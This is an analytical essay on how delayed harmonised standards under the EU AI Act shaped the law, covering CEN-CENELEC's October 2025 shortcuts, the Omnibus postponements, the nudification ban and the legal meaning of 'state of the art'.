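### The shortcuts of October 2025

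In mid-October 2025 the technical boards adopted two exceptional measures for the AI standards. They asked JTC 21 to let small groups of experienced members finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to be published without a formal vote if national bodies had approved it at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Skipping the formal vote saves more than the four weeks the vote now takes under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a general reform of its procedures. When the vote is skipped, JTC 21 also defers comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. For EN 18286, nearly six months passed between the end of the enquiry and adoption, much of it spent on comments and revision.

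This shortcut could let a standard be published with mistakes that national bodies had already reported. It would save no time if the Commission then refused to cite the standard. If the Commission did cite it, companies following a faulty clause would have a presumption of conformity until a corrected edition was cited.

#### The objection from the drafters

MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that the leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) adds that drafters expected the streamlined process to cause serious harm. The affected drafts covered trustworthiness, data sets and bias, where agreement had been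 hardest to reach.

CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary. Each working group would still see its draft for final comments, and the enquiry would remain open to all national members and other interested parties. According to ETUC, JTC 21's chair then prepared an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

The reply is convincing about the vote, because a national body that dislikes a draft can still oppose it at the enquiry. It is less convincing about the drafting groups, because consumer groups and trade unions have no vote and can change little by making final comments on a nearly finished text.

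Working groups can also reach agreement through the ordinary process. The group on EN 18286, the quality management standard, approved its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. But quality management is probably an easier subject than bias, so this doesn't show that the other groups would have reached agreement without help.

The shortcuts had produced no published standard by October 2026, since EN 18286 took the ordinary route. The committee had also planned a technical report to help companies prepare while they waited for the standards, but it was still in development in July.

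### How late standards changed the law

The high-risk duties for systems listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment software, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council delayed these duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. They delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They did this partly because the standards were late. The Omnibus, which made these changes, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

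In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, with final start dates in case they never were. This would have given JTC 21, a private committee, influence over when the law took effect, and companies on the committee might have had a reason to work slowly. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan for and the committee can't delay.

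The delay has a lasting effect on some products. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely. The exception is software meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

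#### Will the extra time be enough?

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a standard would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. Skipping the formal vote could shorten the process by several months, but companies also need time to read a standard, change their systems and prepare the evidence.

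Parliament and Council also gave the Commission and the standards bodies more to write. The Commission must request further documents, including standards where appropriate, to help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together. It must publish guidelines on how the two sets of rules interact by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring products after sale by 2 September, three months before the first duties apply. Some of these documents should reduce paperwork, but writing them will probably require many of the same scarce experts.

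The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining which systems count as high-risk, because officials wanted more time to deal with feedback, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The law firm Arthur Cox reported in June that a draft was available.

### A ban that legislators wrote themselves

During the same eight months, Parliament and Council added bans on "nudification" tools, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, four months after publication of the Omnibus.

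The legislators cited the widespread use of these tools since 2024 as their reason for acting. The ban came quickly, but only after the harm had spread. A standards committee or the AI Office could not have imposed the ban, because only legislators can add a practice to the Act's list of prohibitions.

They also dealt with many details. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system to make such images, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble defines intimate parts, excludes cartoonish images and allows for uses such as medical simulations. People who use an AI system break the law only if they use it to make the banned material.

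Legislators could move quickly here because the central choice was moral and few people would defend these tools. They used only a general phrase to address the hard technical question of how well a safeguard must work.

### Is delegation faster than legislation?

The Omnibus took almost three years less than the first standard, but this comparison makes the legislature look faster than it is. Changing a date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 takes a political agreement and one line of text. The eight months also exclude preparation, since the Commission collected evidence on simplifying its digital laws until 14 October 2025.

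The accuracy standard is a much bigger job. Under the European Commission's request, the standard must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics, taking account of the risks to people. Where justified, it should also supply metrics and levels for particular kinds of system. The request uses "accuracy" to mean a system's ability to do its task, which is broader than the percentage of correct answers. For a hospital scanner, someone has to decide how to count a tumour that the system finds but marks in the wrong place, check that different laboratories get the same result, and persuade the committee to accept the method.

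Parliament could not have written that test in eight months either. Giving the work to experts is still sensible, even though doing so doesn't make it quick.

The formal stages of the standards process account for less of the delay than people might expect. The public enquiry on EN 18286 took twelve weeks out of 24 months. Much of the rest was spent writing, arguing and revising. The Commission was also late with its guidelines, which need no vote or signatures. Faster procedures alone are therefore unlikely to end the delays.

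Delegation has been fastest where one authority could decide and the evidence was clear, as when the US Commerce Department replaced its test for AI chips within a year. The code's chairs could also settle arguments themselves. JTC 21 has no single decision-maker and no clear evidence to work from. Letting one person make the final decisions would speed it up, but a standard on fundamental rights would then depend heavily on who that person was.

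### Which details need frequent revision?

A slow process does little harm if it produces rules that age slowly. The details in AI law differ a lot in this respect:

| Detail | What makes it out of date | A suitable place for it |
|---|---|---|
| Who in a company is responsible, and what records it keeps | Very little | Statute or standard |
| How to measure a system's errors | New kinds of system | Standard |
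| Which attacks a system must withstand | New attacks, sometimes within weeks | A separate list that experts can revise at any time |
| How much training computation triggers extra duties | Larger training runs and better algorithms | Delegated act, with a review at fixed intervals |
| How many sick patients a scanner may miss | Changes in what the public will accept | A decision by elected politicians |

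EN 18286 belongs mostly in the first row. Its rules on responsibilities and records will probably still make sense in 2030, however capable AI becomes, so its two years of drafting did less harm than the same delay would do to a cybersecurity standard. JTC 21 has finished EN 18286, but the standards that will need revising most often are still drafts.

The committee could reduce this problem by keeping changeable material out of the standards, and it has partly done so. To finish the risk-management standard sooner, it set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026. By July a checklist of AI risks was on its work programme as a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. If someone discovers a new way to trick image classifiers, JTC 21 could add it to a report like this without asking the Commission for a new citation. But a company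 could ignore the new entry and keep its presumption of conformity.

Benchmarks need review even more often than lists of attacks do. Suppose a regulator had decided in October 2025 that any agent scoring above 25% on the Remote Labor Index needed extra scrutiny. That threshold would have been ten times the best score at the time, but a model passed it thirteen months later. A rule that relies on a benchmark should therefore name the person who will replace the benchmark and the date of the next review.

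### Wording that updates itself

Legislators can also choose words whose practical meaning changes with technology. The most common such phrase in the AI Act is "state of the art". Providers of high-risk systems must meet their duties in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and developers that sign the safety chapter of the code must keep their frameworks state-of-the-art. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, safeguards against nudification are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

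Suppose an image generator's filter blocks 95% of attempts to undress people in photographs, and no competitor's filter blocks more. Two years later, most competitors block 99.9%. The first company's filter may no longer be adequate, even though nobody has amended the law or revised a standard.

This leaves the company uncertain about what the law requires. No legal text states the 99.9% figure, and the company may learn that its filter has fallen behind only when an authority opens an investigation. A large developer can pay specialists to follow its competitors' methods, but a small one may have to guess or buy more protection than the law requires. A cited standard has the opposite fault, because a company that follows it keeps the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws the citation, even after better methods become common.

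What counts as "state of the art" also changes more slowly than the phrase suggests. In its 2025 request, the Commission defines it as a developed stage of technical capability that is "accepted as good practice", which doesn't necessarily include the latest research. This is fair to companies, which shouldn't have to adopt every new method as soon as a laboratory describes it. But good practice takes time to form, and in parts of AI safety it doesn't exist yet. Where nobody has a reliable method, a duty to follow the state of the art may require very little.

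Developers also influence what the phrase means, even without lobbying, since accepted practice is largely what they do. If the leading companies all tested their models less thoroughly, an authority would find it harder to argue that one of them had fallen below the norm.

A fixed minimum would help with both problems. For the nudification ban, the Commission could publish guidelines with a set of test requests and the minimum share of them that a filter should block, while still expecting more of providers as better methods become common. It would have to replace the requests regularly to keep companies from building filters that worked only on the test. Small providers would then know the least they had to do, and the minimum wouldn't fall if the whole industry became careless.
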